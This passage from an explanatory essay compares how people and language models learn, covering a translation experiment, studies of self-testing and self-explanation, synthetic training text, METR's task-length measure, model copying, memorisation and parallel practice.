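| GPT-4.1, dictionary and examples only | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist, dictionary and full grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

The differences in fluency and accuracy between the linguist and the model are within the margins of error. Shaw and colleagues argue that the linguist should have done much better if the model alone had been bad at using explanations. This counts against a sharp difference between people and models, at least for someone who looks up each sentence in a reference book. It doesn't show what the linguist could have done after a month of study. Neither translated nearly as well as a native speaker, and a grammar book may leave out much of what a learner needs.

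### Testing oneself and explaining a text

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke compared two ways of studying a passage. One group of students read it in four study periods. Another group read it in one period, then spent three writing down everything they could remember, without being told what they had missed. After five minutes, the students who had reread the passage recalled more of it, 83% against 71%. After a week, they recalled 40%, while those who had tested themselves recalled 61%.

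Explaining a text also helps people understand it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each line of a passage about the circulation of the blood, while 10 others read the passage twice. The pupils who explained it improved more, and those who produced the most explanations understood it best.

Some methods for training models on reworded text look similar to the ways pupils study. EntiGraph's passages resemble a pupil's explanations, and generated questions and answers resemble self-testing.

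The resemblance to self-testing is weaker than it looks. Rereading and recalling are different activities for a person, but every step of ordinary training already tests a model, because it predicts the next token and training corrects it. A new wording or a question changes the cue the model predicts from, which is why variety helped in the synthetic-biography experiments.

The students also gained from recalling the passage when no one corrected their answers. A model gains nothing lasting from answering a question unless something stores the result or adjusts its parameters. When a model writes study questions, it usually has the document in its context, so it is not practising recall. It is more like a student making flashcards with the book open, and it learns later, when developers train it on what it wrote.

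Time also affects people and models differently. The benefit of self-testing appeared after a delay, when students who had reread the passage had forgotten more of it than those who had tested themselves. A model's parameters do not change during a week in storage, so a method that helps people remember over time won't necessarily protect a model against catastrophic forgetting.

The amount of text also differs greatly. Chi's pupils read a passage once, line by line, whereas EntiGraph and Active Reading train a model on far more text than the original documents contain. These methods give models some of the variety that helps people learn, but not a person's ability to learn from a single careful reading.

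### The cost of being new to a project

Much of what people learn at work is specific to that workplace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, 2025) compared how long different people needed to resolve issues in the code of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code.

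The contractors could already program. They mainly lacked knowledge of this code, such as where things were and why someone had written them that way. The comparison covers a few issues in one organisation, and the maintainers may also have been faster programmers, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. How to interpret it depends on which person is timed. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. A model that can do "eight-hour tasks", as timed with contractors, may therefore replace much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

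A model without memory starts every task without experience from earlier ones. Suppose a new employee needs ten hours for a first task but speeds up steadily over 20 tasks until each takes one hour. The employee would finish 100 tasks in about 190 hours, while someone who forgot everything after each task would need 1,000 hours.

The time penalty is probably smaller for a model, because it can read a large amount of code in minutes. Knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which customer depends on an odd feature, is harder to make up for. Notes can help, but the early EBR-bench results suggest that they don't always give a newcomer an expert's judgement.

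### Copying, recall and parallel practice

Human experience also has the serious disadvantage that nobody can copy it. When a maintainer leaves, the next one has to spend months learning the code. As Drexler pointed out, a developer can give every copy of a model what one copy has learned.

Llama 3's training text is about as much language as 110,000 children hear, at 100 million words each. If more than 110,000 copies of the model are in use, the training text per copy is less than one child hears. Running more copies does not make the model more sample-efficient, but it makes sample efficiency matter less to the model's owner.

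Exact copying works best when one instance has done the learning. If a thousand copies each spend a month in a different company, combining what they learned is much harder. Their notes may contradict one another, and training one model on all their records can make it forget other things.

Models can also memorise text unusually well. Oh and Linzen describe models that can reproduce long passages of their training data word for word, sometimes after seeing them only a few times. Most people could not recite the Declaration of Independence after reading it a few times. A model can be more sample-efficient than a person at this kind of learning, which is another reason to doubt that any single figure could cover all learning.

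Language models also have a better memory than people for the current text. When a passage occurs twice in the same document, a model can predict the second occurrence with almost complete confidence, while people read it more slowly than they would if they remembered it perfectly. Models also have less trouble than people in keeping track of nested sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt".

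Such a memory isn't always enough, since GPT-5 still chose wrong words with the whole vocabulary of Petty and colleagues' languages in its context.

Oh and Linzen see this memory as a problem for scientists who use models to study human reading. As language models got better at predicting words, their predictions at first matched people's reading times more closely, but after a certain point the match got worse. The models could predict names and facts that would have surprised most readers. A more capable model can therefore be a worse guide to how people learn and read.

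Copies can also practise at the same time. The time that learning takes is

time = trials needed / (number of copies × trials per copy per hour)

A model can learn a skill in less time than a person even if it is much less sample-efficient, because it can run more trials per hour. Suppose a person needs 100 trials and can do one an hour. A model needs a million, 10,000 times as many, but 10,000 copies can each do ten an hour. The person takes 100 hours and the model takes 10. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days. A person playing two games a day would need about 6,700 years to play that many.

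This advantage applies only to tasks that are grindable in Patel's sense, since a thousand copies running a thousand shops would still have to wait a year to learn which shops made a profit that year.
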